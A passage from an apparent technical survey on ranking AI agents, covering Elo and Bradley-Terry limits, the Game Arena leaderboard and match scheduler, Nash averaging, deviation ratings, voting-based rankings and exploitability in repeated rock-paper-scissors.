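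with the sum now running over all agents, including i. F is the same function for every agent, and it rises as r(i) rises. An agent with a higher total score must therefore have a higher rating, and vice versa.

The argument doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to be true. Take the three Go programs whose results form a cycle. A Bradley-Terry fit to those three results puts the policy version of AlphaGo 49 Elo points above the value version, and the value version 123 points above Zen:

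| Pairing | Observed score of the first program | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version against value version | 30% | 57% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 73% |
| Value version against Zen | 40% | 67% |

The fit reproduces all three programs' totals, and therefore the order of their averages. The policy version's percentages, for example, add up to 130 in both columns. But two of the three predicted winners are wrong.

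*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) proves a more general version, in which some opponents may appear more often than others, provided the proportions are the same for everyone. By the same reasoning, if every tested agent in a two-player game plays a fixed panel of baselines in the same proportions, ratings and averages rank the tested agents identically.

This also means that a rating doesn't remove the influence of the pool. In rock-paper-scissors with a second rock player, the player that always plays paper has the highest average, so it also gets the highest rating. The fit puts it 92 points above the rock players and 184 above the scissors player, even though the scissors player beats it every time.

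### When the schedule is unequal and the model is wrong

Ratings are therefore most useful when schedules differ. Unfortunately, this is also when they depend most on the model being right.

Tang and colleagues construct an example with five players and no cycles. Player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of games and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else. However, the schedule contains only four pairings, 1–2, 2–4, 3–5 and 4–5, all equally frequent. With unlimited data, the fitted rating of player 3 is about 640 points above that of player 2, which implies that player 3 would win 98% of games between them.

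The error comes from adding up rating differences along a chain. Player 3 beats player 5 in 99% of games, so it is rated 798 points above player 5. Player 2 never plays player 5, so the gap between them is calculated through player 4. Player 2 beats player 4 in 70% of games, which adds 147 points, and player 4 beats player 5 in 51%, which adds 7, so player 2 is rated only 154 points above player 5. A direct match would have shown player 2 also beating player 5 in 99% of games. Raw averages do no better here, since player 3 averages 99% and player 2 about 36%.

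Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that whenever the results don't fit the model exactly, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses chains like the one above. If two routes between the same players give different totals, a schedule built on one route will produce different ratings from one built on the other. They also show that a unique set of ratings exists only if the schedule links all the players, directly or through others.

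Real results don't fit the model exactly. Tang and colleagues tested it on eight collections of results, including online chess and Go, professional tennis, Scrabble and Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models. For most of the collections, they fitted ratings to half of the games and checked whether those ratings improved predictions for the other half beyond a fresh Bradley-Terry fit. If the model were true, the earlier ratings shouldn't have improved the predictions. They rejected the model for all eight collections.

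Yet Elo and its close relatives predicted the next result better than more flexible systems in six of the eight. In tennis, Elo had an average prediction loss of 0.624 (lower is better), compared with 0.637 for a system that gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles, and 0.682 for one that tracked the win rate of each pair. Most tennis players rarely face any particular opponent, so the flexible systems have too little data to learn from. They did better on Hearthstone, where 27 types of card deck had played thousands of games each. A handful of programs that can play many games against each other overnight is probably more like Hearthstone than tennis.

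### Game Arena: one rating from ten games

The largest recent application to AI agents is Game Arena, a platform where large language models play against each other. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle, describes how it ranks 39 models across ten games. Five are board games in which both players can see the whole position: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. Poker, Dark Hex and a bargaining game involve hidden information. In the other two, Word Association and the Coin Game, two copies of one model form a team against two copies of another.

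Scores in these games have no common unit, so the team reduces each match between two models to a win, a draw or a loss, even in poker, where a match consists of 100 hands. This discards the margin of victory. It also changes the bargaining game, where both sides can do well. A model that gets a good deal but slightly less than its opponent loses the match, while a failed negotiation that leaves both with nothing presumably counts as a draw.

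The team then fits one Bradley-Terry rating per model to all ten games together. Each match in game g has weight 1/N(g), where N(g) is the number of matches in that game, so poker, with 29,932 matches, counts no more than chess, with 8,838.

#### Deciding which matches to play

A scheduler decides separately for each game which pairs need more matches. The team played 147,015 matches, 61.7% fewer than the 384,200 it would have taken to play every scheduled pair up to a fixed quota, and spent $1.44 million instead of an estimated $3.81 million.

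About every four minutes, it fits a Bradley-Terry model to the finished matches of one game. For each pair that has met, it takes the fitted difference in strength, d(i,j), and that difference's approximate variance

V(i,j) = C(i,i) + C(j,j) − 2C(i,j)

where C holds the estimated variances and covariances of the strengths. Its confidence that it has the two models in the right order is

q(i,j) = Φ(|d(i,j)| / √V(i,j))

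Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so q runs from 0.5, a coin toss, to 1. It reaches 0.95 when the difference is about 1.64 times its standard error.

Up to 0.95, the pair keeps its full quota T, which in most games is 20 matches for each order of play. Above that, the quota shrinks to

(1 − x³) · T, with x = (q − 0.95) / 0.05

rounded down. At q = 0.98, x is 0.6 and a quota of 20 falls to 15. At q = 0.99 it falls to 9. If later results lower the confidence, the quota rises again. The scheduler can also have a pair replay the same random starting conditions with the seats swapped, which reduces the influence of luck and seat advantage.

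Most of the effort therefore goes to close contests. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other used 95.6% of their quota, compared with 15.5% for pairs at least 500 points apart. The scheduler wrongly counted each team match as four results, so its confidence estimates rose too quickly in the two team games. Across the other eight games, it still saved 61.9% of the quota.

Plomecka and colleagues tested the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played a full schedule of 6,120 games. The scheduler selected games from the stored results, in 200 random orders. On average it stopped after 1,462 games, and its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.978 with the full tournament's. That coefficient is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair, so 0.978 means agreement on 98.9% of pairs. Spreading the same number of games evenly gave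 a correlation of 0.959.

The scheduler was less successful at picking the winner. The top two models were only 6.7 points apart in the full tournament, and the scheduler put the runner-up first in 77.5% of the replays, compared with 47.0% for even spreading. Its ratings were also slightly further from the full tournament's.

The replay leaves largely untested how the scheduler handles a low-rated model that beats a particular high-rated one. The confidence for a pair comes from the whole Bradley-Terry fit, including both models' results against other opponents. If those results favor the high-rated model, the scheduler may stop after a few matches between the two. The comparison with the full tournament can't reveal this problem, because the reference ranking also comes from a Bradley-Terry fit.

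#### The leaderboard

These are the top six models as of November 2026, with 95% intervals that the team obtained by refitting the ratings to resampled matches:

| Model | Overall rating | 95% interval | Rank in chess | Rank in Dots and Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424.1 | 416.2 to 431.6 | 1 | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361.1 | 354.3 to 368.1 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356.1 | 348.6 to 363.5 | 8 | 1 |
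| GPT-6 Astra | 313.3 | 306.1 to 320.8 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 283.6 | 276.5 to 290.1 | 9 | 12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 278.4 | 271.6 to 285.2 | 10 | 4 |

Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly ahead, although its 63-point lead corresponds to an expected score of only 59% against the runner-up. The order of Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 is uncertain.

The last column shows that a single rating can obscure large differences in performance between games. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first in six of the nine games it played, second in two, and last of 39 in Dots and Boxes. Its expected score against Claude Fable 5.2 is about 60% under the overall ratings but less than 1% under the ratings fitted to Dots and Boxes alone. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their leaderboard assumes one transitive strength can summarise performance across games. They also publish separate ratings for each game, which are the better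 guide to performance in a particular game.

#### What the anchor holds still

Only differences between ratings matter, so any rating scale needs a fixed point. When Game Arena grew from 23 to 39 models, the team held the average rating of 15 unchanged models at its earlier value of 165.5. Setting the weakest model to zero instead would raise every existing model's rating whenever a weaker one was added.

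This keeps newcomers from moving the whole scale, but unchanged models can still move relative to each other. GPT-5.5, for example, fell from 310.6 to 283.6, and its old and new intervals don't overlap, while GPT-5.4 mini gained 19 points. The models' order was more stable than their ratings, as only 2 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models swapped places. The team states that all the ratings depend on the pool of models, the set of games, the rules for filtering matches and the matches observed.

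Ratings also depend on the schedule, as the theorem of Hamilton and colleagues implies. Plomecka and colleagues removed each model in turn and simulated its return, using the ratings for each game to generate its results. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their actual ratings. Luck explains almost none of this drop, since replacing the simulated results with their expected values moved no model by more than 2.5 points. The simulated scheduler assigned only two matches to nearly all of the most lopsided pairings, whereas the real one had assigned an average of 6.9. This gave more weight to close contests, which pulled the top models towards the middle.

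When the team ranked the models by their average win rates across games, only 31 of the 741 pairs changed order and the same five models stayed at the top, even though strong models mostly play other strong models. Anyone reporting the average should still note that opponents differed from model to model, and the changes in order matter to anyone choosing between the models in those 31 pairs.

### Elo in tests of active evaluation

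Active evaluation means choosing which comparisons to make as the results come in. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares ranking methods for this problem. In each of 10,000 rounds, a method picks a task and two agents, receives their scores and updates its ranking. Most of the methods, including Elo, pick at random. Elo treats the agent with the higher score on the task as the winner, since the agents do not play each other.

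The table gives the share of pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order, averaged over all rounds, for eight agents. The artificial tasks are those on which the agents' order varied little from task to task. Soft Condorcet Optimization is a newer method that adjusts ratings to reduce the number of disagreements with the observed results.

| Method | 50 artificial tasks | 57 Atari video games |
|---|---|---|
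| Plain average of scores | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Elo, fitted to all results so far | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Lanctot and colleagues conclude that Elo is consistently reliable despite its known theoretical failures. The plain average was the best of the three on the artificial tasks and by far the worst on Atari, even after the researchers rescaled each game's scores to 0 to 100.

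The Atari result is weaker evidence for adjusting to opponents than it looks. The method picked agents evenly at random, so by the proof above its Elo ranking should be almost the same as a ranking by the share of comparisons won. Elo's advantage there comes from counting wins instead of points. The reference ranking also favors Elo. Nobody knows the true order of the agents, so the researchers used the order that agreed best with the 57 separate game rankings. That order ignores the size of the scores, as Elo does. An agent that wins narrowly in most games and loses badly in a few ranks high in it, but an evaluator who cares about the bad losses may prefer the average score.

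## Letting the results decide how much each opponent counts

Plain averages and fitted ratings both depend on how many agents of each kind are in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that people are poorly equipped to choose those numbers. Agents that look different can play alike, and an evaluator may discover this only after publishing the ranking. The researchers propose computing each opponent's weight from the payoff table, so that adding a duplicate or a weak agent doesn't change the other agents' scores.

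### What one extra copy does

Their example has three agents in a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 99% of games. They convert each win rate p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 for an even match, +4.6 for a 99% win rate and −4.6 for a 1% win rate. Each agent's average includes a zero for playing against itself.

| Agent | against A | against B | against C | Average | against a copy of C | Average with the copy |
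|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | −4.6 | −1.15 |
| B | −4.6 | 0 | +4.6 | 0 | +4.6 | +1.15 |
| C | +4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the pool contains one copy of C, all three agents average a score of zero. Adding a second copy of C puts B first and A last, although no agent plays differently. Elo ratings shift in the same direction.

Copies can also distort Elo ratings when there is no cycle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. Elo ratings fitted to these results predict that A will beat C in 78% of games. With ten copies of B in the pool, the prediction drops to about 63%, because most of the results being fitted are now the close ones against B.

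Weak agents bias the average in much the same way. Suppose a fourth agent, D, joins the original cycle and loses to A in 99% of games, to B in 75% and to C in 60%. The averages become +1.15 for A, +0.27 for B and +0.10 for C. A now leads only because it beats D more often than B and C do, although all three usually beat D.

Evaluators rarely add exact copies on purpose, but a team that saves its program every week, or trains one design on several datasets, will soon fill its pool with near-copies. Some baselines in the Diplodocus test were variations on one design.

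### Nash averaging, step by step

Nash averaging, the method of Balduzzi and colleagues, starts from the table of log-odds. The table is antisymmetric, so if one player's entry against another is +4.6, the other's entry against it is −4.6. A(i,j) is the entry in row i and column j.

The next step is to treat the table as a game whose moves are the agents. Two imaginary players each choose a team, which is a set of probabilities over the agents. If the first player picks agent i with probability p(i) and the second picks agent j with probability q(j), the first player receives

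Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i) · A(i,j) · q(j)

and the second player receives the negative of that. This is a two-player zero-sum game, so it has an equilibrium, and the equilibrium teams are those that no agent beats on average:

Σⱼ A(i,j) · p(j) ≤ 0 for every agent i

If one agent beats all the others, the only such team is that agent alone. In the three-agent cycle, the only such team is one third of each agent.

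Several teams can satisfy the condition. When the table includes a copy of C, a team with one third A and one third B qualifies however it divides the last third between C and the copy. Nash averaging picks the qualifying team with the highest entropy, −Σ p(i) ln p(i), which is larger the more evenly a team spreads its weight. Exactly one qualifying team has the highest entropy, because any blend of two qualifying teams also qualifies, and a blend of two different teams with equal entropy has higher entropy than either. In the example, the chosen team gives A and B one third each, and C and its copy one sixth each.

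Each agent's score is then its average log-odds against the chosen team:

n(i) = Σⱼ A(i,j) · p(j)

A scores 4.6/3 − 4.6/6 − 4.6/6 = 0. B, C and the copy also score 0, so the extra copy has no effect.

The same reasoning works for any table. Two identical agents have identical columns, so only their combined weight affects anyone's score, and the entropy rule divides that weight equally between them. Weak agents get no weight. In the example with D, the team remains one third each of A, B and C, which all still score 0, while D scores −2.0.

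Every agent with a positive weight scores exactly 0, and the others score 0 or less, so Nash averaging often leaves several agents tied at the top. When the results fit a single scale of strength, all the weight goes to the strongest agent, and every other agent's score is its log-odds of beating that agent.

### The AlphaGo and Zen cycle

The Go programs from the first section form a real cycle. AlphaGo's value version usually beats its policy version, the policy version always beats Zen, and Zen usually beats the value version. The policy version's 100% win rate against Zen has infinite log-odds, so an evaluator has to cap the rate before converting it.

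With win rates capped at 99%, Nash averaging gives the value version 79% of the weight, Zen 14% and the policy version 7%. In a three-way cycle, each agent's weight is proportional to the log-odds between the other two. The value version gets the most because the policy version's win over Zen is the most lopsided result. Raising the cap to 99.9% changes the weights to 85%, 10% and 5%.

All three programs score 0 under either cap. The plain average put the policy version first, partly because it beat Zen by a large margin. A tie seems fairer, since each program loses to one of the others, but it doesn't help someone choose which one to enter in a tournament.

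For predicting individual matches, Balduzzi and colleagues propose a separate tool called multidimensional Elo. It gives each agent i a rating r(i) and two further numbers, c(i) and d(i), and replaces the difference in ratings with

r(i) − r(j) + c(i) · d(j) − d(i) · c(j)

The last two terms can represent a cycle. The researchers fitted both systems to seven variants of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. Ordinary Elo again got two of the three winners in the cycle wrong. Multidimensional Elo got all three right, giving the value version of AlphaGo a 72% chance of beating the policy version, the policy version a 98% chance of beating Zen, and Zen a 55% chance of beating the value version. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* points out that copies can still distort multidimensional Elo.

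### Objections to computed weights

#### Small changes can move the weights a long way

Balduzzi and colleagues give an example of this problem themselves. It combines a cycle among three agents, here called X, Y and Z, with a small amount of ordinary superiority, ε, which favours X over Y and Y over Z. The weights jump when ε passes 0.5. These are the values just before and just after:

| | ε = 0.49 | ε = 0.51 |
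|---|---|---|
| X's win rate against Y | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Y's win rate against Z | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| X's win rate against Z | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Weights of X, Y, Z | 49.7%, 0.7%, 49.7% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Nash averages of X, Y, Z | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −1.51, −0.02 |
| Plain averages of X, Y, Z | +0.49, 0, −0.49 | +0.51, 0, −0.51 |

The plain averages hardly change, but Y drops from a tie for first place to clear last, mainly because the win rate between X and Z changes by one point. Even after 10,000 games between X and Z, the standard error of that win rate would be half a point, so chance alone could decide where Y ranks.

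A theorem guarantees that if no entry in the measured table is wrong by more than some amount e, no opposing team can gain more than e on average against the chosen team. In the example, no entry changes by more than 0.04, so the old team of roughly half X and half Z remains almost unbeatable. But the theorem covers only the team, not the scores of individual agents, which are what most people want from an evaluation. Balduzzi and colleagues call the property "quite weak" and note that a known smoother approximation loses the protection against copies.

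Sampling error also means that two true copies will almost never have identical measured results, but this has little effect on the scores. If C appears to beat its copy in 51% of their games, C gets the whole one-third weight and the copy gets none. The copy's score falls to −0.01, and A and B stay at 0.

#### Most of the data may count for nothing

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* tests Nash averaging on eight learning agents and 54 Atari video games. The agents don't play each other, so the games take the place of opponents. One imaginary player chooses among the agents, and the other chooses the games on which those agents do worst.

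The method gave all the weight to four of the 54 games: Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture. When the researchers added a human player and an agent that moves at random, the method again used four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. The human also replaced one of the four agents that had tied for first place.

The researchers found the same pattern in AgentBench, a set of eight practical tasks for language models. A web-shopping task received 86.5% of the weight, and a household task received the rest. GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping, and with these weights it tied with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

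A defender can answer that a duplicate or a very weak opponent should get zero weight. This is a good answer when the weights come from agents playing each other, because an opponent then has to be strong to count. It is less convincing for tasks, since the method favours tasks that are hard for the current agents, whether or not those tasks matter to anyone. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that Nash averaging takes an adversarial view and call it "a harsh master".

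#### The evaluator loses control

An evaluator may know that half of an agent's future opponents will be imitation agents, but Nash averaging has no input for that information. If a pool contains ten similar agents because most real players use that style, counting them as one also discards the best available evidence about which opponents the tested agent will meet.

Balduzzi and colleagues accept that a user may have good reason to disagree with the computed weights. The case for the method is strongest when nobody knows who the future opponents will be, because equal weights are then just as arbitrary as the computed ones and easier to manipulate.

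#### A missing type of opponent stays missing

If C is removed from the three-agent cycle, A beats B, the only opponent left, so A gets all the weight and B's score falls to −4.6. Adding a single C back makes all three tie. The scores depend heavily on whether the pool contains C, but not on how many copies of C it contains.

Evaluators can include every agent they can find, since extra agents only add computing time. This removes one common reason for leaving an agent out, but the pool will still lack any style of play that nobody has programmed yet.

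### More players and shared interests

The guarantee about copies holds only in two-player zero-sum games. In these games, all equilibria have the same value and any blend of equilibrium strategies is another equilibrium, so the entropy rule can select one consistently. In other games, the equilibria can be separate from one another and give different payoffs.

The difficulty appears in a game where two people each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both go to Bach, the first person gets 3 points and the second gets 2. If both go to Stravinsky, those scores are reversed, and if they split up, neither gets anything. Going to Bach is therefore the better choice for both when judged against the Bach equilibrium, but the worse one when judged against the Stravinsky equilibrium. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium to use.

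Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid the choice by using coarse correlated equilibria. Imagine a mediator who draws a joint plan at random, with one strategy for each player. The probabilities σ form a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would do better on average by ignoring the mediator and always using one particular strategy. Player p's average gain from switching permanently to strategy s is

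δ(p,s) = Σₐ σ(a) · [G(p; s, a₋ₚ) − G(p; a)]

where a is a joint plan, a₋ₚ is the other players' part of it and G is player p's payoff. In an equilibrium, none of these gains is positive.

Many sets of probabilities satisfy this condition. To choose among them, the procedure makes the largest gain as small as possible, fixes the gains that can't go any lower, and repeats this for the rest until every gain is fixed. These fixed gains are the ratings. A player who always used a strategy rated −1 instead of following the mediator would score 1 point less on average.

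In the concert game, the procedure leads to a fair coin flip that sends both people to Bach on heads and both to Stravinsky on tails. Each person then averages 2.5. If the first person always goes to Bach, they get 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average, so Bach's rating is −1. If they always go to Stravinsky, they average 1, so Stravinsky's rating is −1.5. For the second person, the two ratings are swapped.

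Now suppose both people can reach the Bach concert by bus or by tram, and the choice of transport makes no difference to what they get out of it. The plain averages below treat each of the other person's options as equally likely.

| Second person's choice | Plain average, one route | Plain average, two routes | Deviation rating, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 1.00 | 1.33 | −1.5 |
| Stravinsky | 1.50 | 1.00 | −1 |

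The tram switches the plain average from favouring Stravinsky to favouring Bach, but the deviation ratings stay the same. A copied strategy adds a condition that is already in the list, and moving probability between the copies doesn't change anyone's gains. Marris and colleagues prove that copies never change deviation ratings, for any number of players and any payoffs. In two-player zero-sum games, the ratings equal Nash averages up to a constant.

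The researchers' own example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose 8 points if they make the same choice and some wins are worth more than others. The plain average ranks rock first, then paper, then an agent that plays the equilibrium mixture, then scissors. Deviation ratings rate all four at about −2.8. When the researchers filled the pool with agents that mostly play paper, the plain average moved scissors to the top, but the four remained tied under deviation ratings.

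They also tested whether the ratings help develop agents. They started with eight random strategies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. In a zero-sum version of poker, both plain averages and deviation ratings moved the population closer to equilibrium. In Sheriff, a negotiation game where the players' interests partly overlap, only deviation ratings did. The strategies' average payoffs were about the same under both methods, so the benefit of deviation ratings was greater stability.

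Researchers now also apply this approach to language models. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) argue that Elo leaderboards built on user prompts can reinforce biases in those prompts, and they treat evaluation as a three-player game. Marris and colleagues use a similar design with 18 LiveBench tasks. Two players each choose a model, and a third chooses a task and earns more when the two models' scores are further apart, so it isn't rewarded for choosing tasks that no model can do. On data from August 2024, four models tied for first place, each with a different strength. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood out at coding and GPT-4o at a task called Connections.

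Deviation ratings are hard to use for a game like Diplomacy because they need data on the payoffs for every lineup. Eight agents can form 3,432 lineups, so playing 100 games with each would take 343,200 games. The plain average in the Diplodocus test used 1,000 games per tested agent.

An older method, α-Rank, also handles any number of players. It simulates a population for each seat, in which new strategies occasionally appear and tend to take over if they score better. Strategies that survive for a larger share of the time rank higher. On the eight Atari agents, α-Rank gave some weight to all 54 games, unlike Nash averaging. But Marris and colleagues note that copies can change its results. *αα-Rank* (Yang, Tutunov and colleagues, 2020) also shows that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of players. With seven seats and eight agents, there are 8⁷, or about 2.1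 million, combinations to track.

### Treating each game as a vote

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* offers an alternative based on voting theory. Each task or game acts as a voter that ranks the agents, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Only the order counts, so scores from different games don't need to be on a common scale, as they do for Nash averaging. On the raw Atari scores, Nash averaging would have put all its weight on a skiing game simply because that game's scores are large negative numbers.

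The choice of rule can change the ranking. In a small example from the paper, three agents compete in five events. The rankings are A, B, C in one event; A, C, B in one; C, A, B in two; and B, C, A in one. C beats each of the other two in three of the five events, so any rule that always elects such a winner puts C first. The Borda rule, which gives 2 points for first place and 1 for second, ties A and C on 6 points. Elo also ties them.

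Voting theorists have studied copies since well before machine learning, under the name of independence of clones. Clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other. Lanctot and colleagues create them for their tests by inserting each copy directly ahead of or behind the original in every ranking. Ranked pairs, the Schulze method and maximal lotteries, three of the rules in the 2023 paper, resist such copies. Maximal lotteries solve the same kind of game as Nash averaging, but each entry in the table is the number of voters who prefer one agent minus the number who prefer the other.

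#### Should duplicated tasks count once?

Balduzzi and colleagues want a second copy of a task or an agent to change nothing. The 2023 paper rejects this for tasks because it leaves an evaluator with no way to say that one task is more important than another.

The objection is even clearer when each voter is a single game. If A finishes ahead of B in 90 games out of 100, a method that treats identical rankings as duplicates would reduce this to one vote each way and produce a tie, discarding the evidence in the repeated results. Whether repetition is also evidence among tasks depends on why the duplicates exist. Fifty similar prompts are evidence of demand if they come from 50 users, but not if they all come from one developer.

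Voting was also more stable when the set of agents changed. Adding the human and the random agent to the Atari data barely affected the order of the original eight agents. However, voting ignores margins, so a Diplomacy player who finishes with 17 supply centres gets the same credit for beating a player with 16 as for beating one with none.

#### The test on human Diplomacy games

The researchers tested their approach on 31,049 games of Diplomacy that 52,958 people played on the webDiplomacy site between 2008 and 2019. They treated each game as a vote that ranked its seven players by their final number of supply centres. To calculate Elo ratings, they converted each game into 21 head-to-head results, one for every pair of players.

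Each of 50 random splits used 28,049 games to rank the players and the other 3,000 to test the ranking. The error for a test game was the number of pairs of players who finished in the opposite order to the one predicted.

| Voting rule | What it counts | Error compared with Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | opponents beaten head to head, with half a point for a tie | significantly lower, and the lowest of all |
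| Approval | finishes in the top two, or in the top three | significantly lower |
| Plurality | first places | slightly lower, not significant |
| Borda | points for each place | significantly higher |

This is good evidence that Elo isn't the best predictor for a seven-player game, but weak evidence for the clone-resistant rules. Neither Copeland nor approval voting is clone-resistant. Maximal lotteries is, but its table for this many players would have about 2.8 billion entries.

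The average player also appeared in only 4.1 games. Approval voting adds up good finishes, so a frequent player collects more points than an equally skilled one who plays rarely. If frequent players also tend to be better, approval voting gains accuracy from how often each person plays, which Elo uses less directly. The researchers acknowledge that uneven participation could affect the results, but they did not correct for it.

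### Weighting by similarity

Some recent work looks for duplicates directly instead of inferring them from results. Spectral Ratings, a Google DeepMind method, uses a language model to map test questions so that similar ones lie close together (AI Evaluation Digest, *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest*, 2026). It then adjusts for how crowded each region is, so that a cluster of near-duplicates counts about as much as one unique question. The researchers found 740 exact or near copies in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, of which 212 were exact.

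*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) develops clone-resistant weights for any collection of items with a measurable distance between them. If an evaluator already knows which items belong together, each group gets the same total weight, which its members share. Distances are useful when the groups have no clear boundaries, as with a series of agents that each differ slightly from the last.

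Applying this to a pool of game-playing agents would require a distance between agents, such as how often two programs choose different moves in the same positions. The evaluator would keep some control, and the weights wouldn't depend on a fragile equilibrium. Choosing the distance is difficult, though. As AI Evaluation Digest points out, Spectral Ratings replaces a bias in the choice of questions with errors in the language model's measure of similarity. Two MMLU questions, for example, are identical except that one asks about a "price ceiling" and the other about a "price floor", which are opposites in economics. Two game programs could likewise make almost all the same moves but differ on the one that an opponent can exploit.

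## Reporting the worst opponent beside the average: repeated rock-paper-scissors

Any average, however it is weighted, can hide one opponent that beats an agent badly. Lanctot and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report both how much an agent earns on average, which reinforcement-learning researchers usually measure, and its exploitability, which game theorists often measure. They argue that neither number is generally enough alone. A strong average doesn't prove that an agent is hard to exploit, since trained exploiters have beaten even expert-level Go programs. An agent that nobody can exploit may also earn nothing from opponents who make mistakes.

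The agents play repeated rock-paper-scissors as a test. No choice is better than another in a single round, so the only skill is predicting the opponent from earlier rounds. But an agent that acts on its predictions may become predictable itself.

### The tournament programs

The 43 programs in the pool come from two competitions that Darse Billings of the University of Alberta ran in 1999 and 2000. A match lasted 1,000 rounds, opponents were anonymous, and programs kept no memory of earlier matches. Competitors wrote 25 of the programs. The other 18 are seed programs, a standard set of simple opponents that the first competition supplied. One always plays rock, one cycles through the three choices, one plays whatever beats the opponent's last move, and one plays a sequence based on the digits of pi. Some of the seed programs are deliberately weak, and the entrants knew this in advance.

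The weak programs matter because equilibrium play, which averages zero against everyone in this game, can't profit from their mistakes. Billings (1999), in *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, refused to accept random play as an entry and told entrants that it would finish in the middle of the rankings anyway. Billings called random play "optimal" but not "maximal", because a maximal player takes some risk to exploit weaker opponents. If the pool contained only random players, every agent would average zero, and the test couldn't distinguish between them.

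The competition already had two rankings. One added up the points from every match, which rewarded programs that beat weak opponents by large margins. According to Bédard-Couture and Kharma's *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm*, the other counted only matches won and treated any result between −50 and +50 as a tie. About 95% of matches between two random players would end in that range.

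Iocaine Powder, by Dan Egnor, won the first competition. It predicts the opponent's next move in several ways, some based on how often the opponent has made each choice and others on similar stretches earlier in the match. It then considers several responses to each prediction, including ones that assume the opponent is trying to outguess it, and plays the strategy that would have worked best so far. Greenberg, by Andrzej Nagorko, extended this design and won the second competition.

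### Three measures

Here the pool score s(i) is the average of agent i's match scores, u(i,j), with equal weight on each of the 43 programs. The largest loss is how much the agent loses to the program that does best against it:

e(i) = −minⱼ u(i,j)

Lanctot and colleagues call this within-population exploitability. It covers only the opponents in the pool, unlike ordinary exploitability. The combined score is s(i) − e(i).

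Greenberg has a pool score of 288.15 and a largest loss of 3.65, so its combined score is 284.50. The table compares it with seven other tournament programs, including RandBot, which plays at random. The ranks are among all 43 programs.

| Program | Pool score | Largest loss | Combined score | Rank by pool score | Rank by combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 | 1 | 1 |
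| Iocaine Powder | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 | 2 | 2 |
| PhasenBott | 232.25 | 111.71 | 120.54 | 3 | 7 |
| HalBot | 212.43 | 176.23 | 36.20 | 4 | 15 |
| Biopic | 196.36 | 36.66 | 159.70 | 6 | 3 |
| RussRocker4 | 172.33 | 529.75 | −357.42 | 8 | 29 |
| Shofar | 152.01 | 16.87 | 135.14 | 11 | 5 |
| RandBot | 0.23 | 1.20 | −0.96 | 27 | 17 |

The top two keep their places, but many others change rank. RussRocker4 drops 21 places because one opponent beats it by about 530 points a match. RandBot rises ten places without beating anyone by a meaningful margin.

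Greenberg does better than five of the other programs against every opponent in the pool, so no change in the weights could put any of those five ahead of it on average. Each of the remaining 37 does at least as well as Greenberg against at least one opponent, so Greenberg's lead over them depends to some extent on the weights.

### What the largest loss adds for learning agents

Lanctot and colleagues also tested agents that learn, along with four sizes of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. They gave the language model the match history, took its most likely prediction for the opponent's next move, and played the move that beats it. The model had no training on the game.

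| Agent | Pool score | Largest loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopRL, trained against the pool | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 198.6 | 165.4 | 33.2 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 177.2 | 174.7 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla, 400 million | 110.1 | 323.0 | −212.9 |
| Regret minimiser | 164.77 | 16.27 | 148.51 |
| Q-learning, remembering 10 rounds | −0.52 | 8.62 | −9.14 |
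| Uniform random play | 0.00 | 9.31 | −9.31 |

The language model results show most clearly why the worst opponent should be reported beside the average. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the average score against the pool by only 2.4 points but cut the largest loss to any one opponent by about 120. The average alone would suggest that the extra size hardly helped.

The large model's average also depends heavily on a few opponents. It beats six of the 43 programs by 846 to 1,000 points a match, and those six account for two thirds of its pool score. It loses on average to 15 programs, but each of those averages covers only ten matches, so the smaller losses could be chance.

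The regret minimiser starts with a few simple rules, such as playing what beats the opponent's last move, and relies more on whichever rules have been working. Another version, which learned separately for each possible outcome of the previous round, had a higher pool score of 178.08 but a largest loss of 91.32. Using the simple rules lowered the average score by 13 points and the largest loss by 75.

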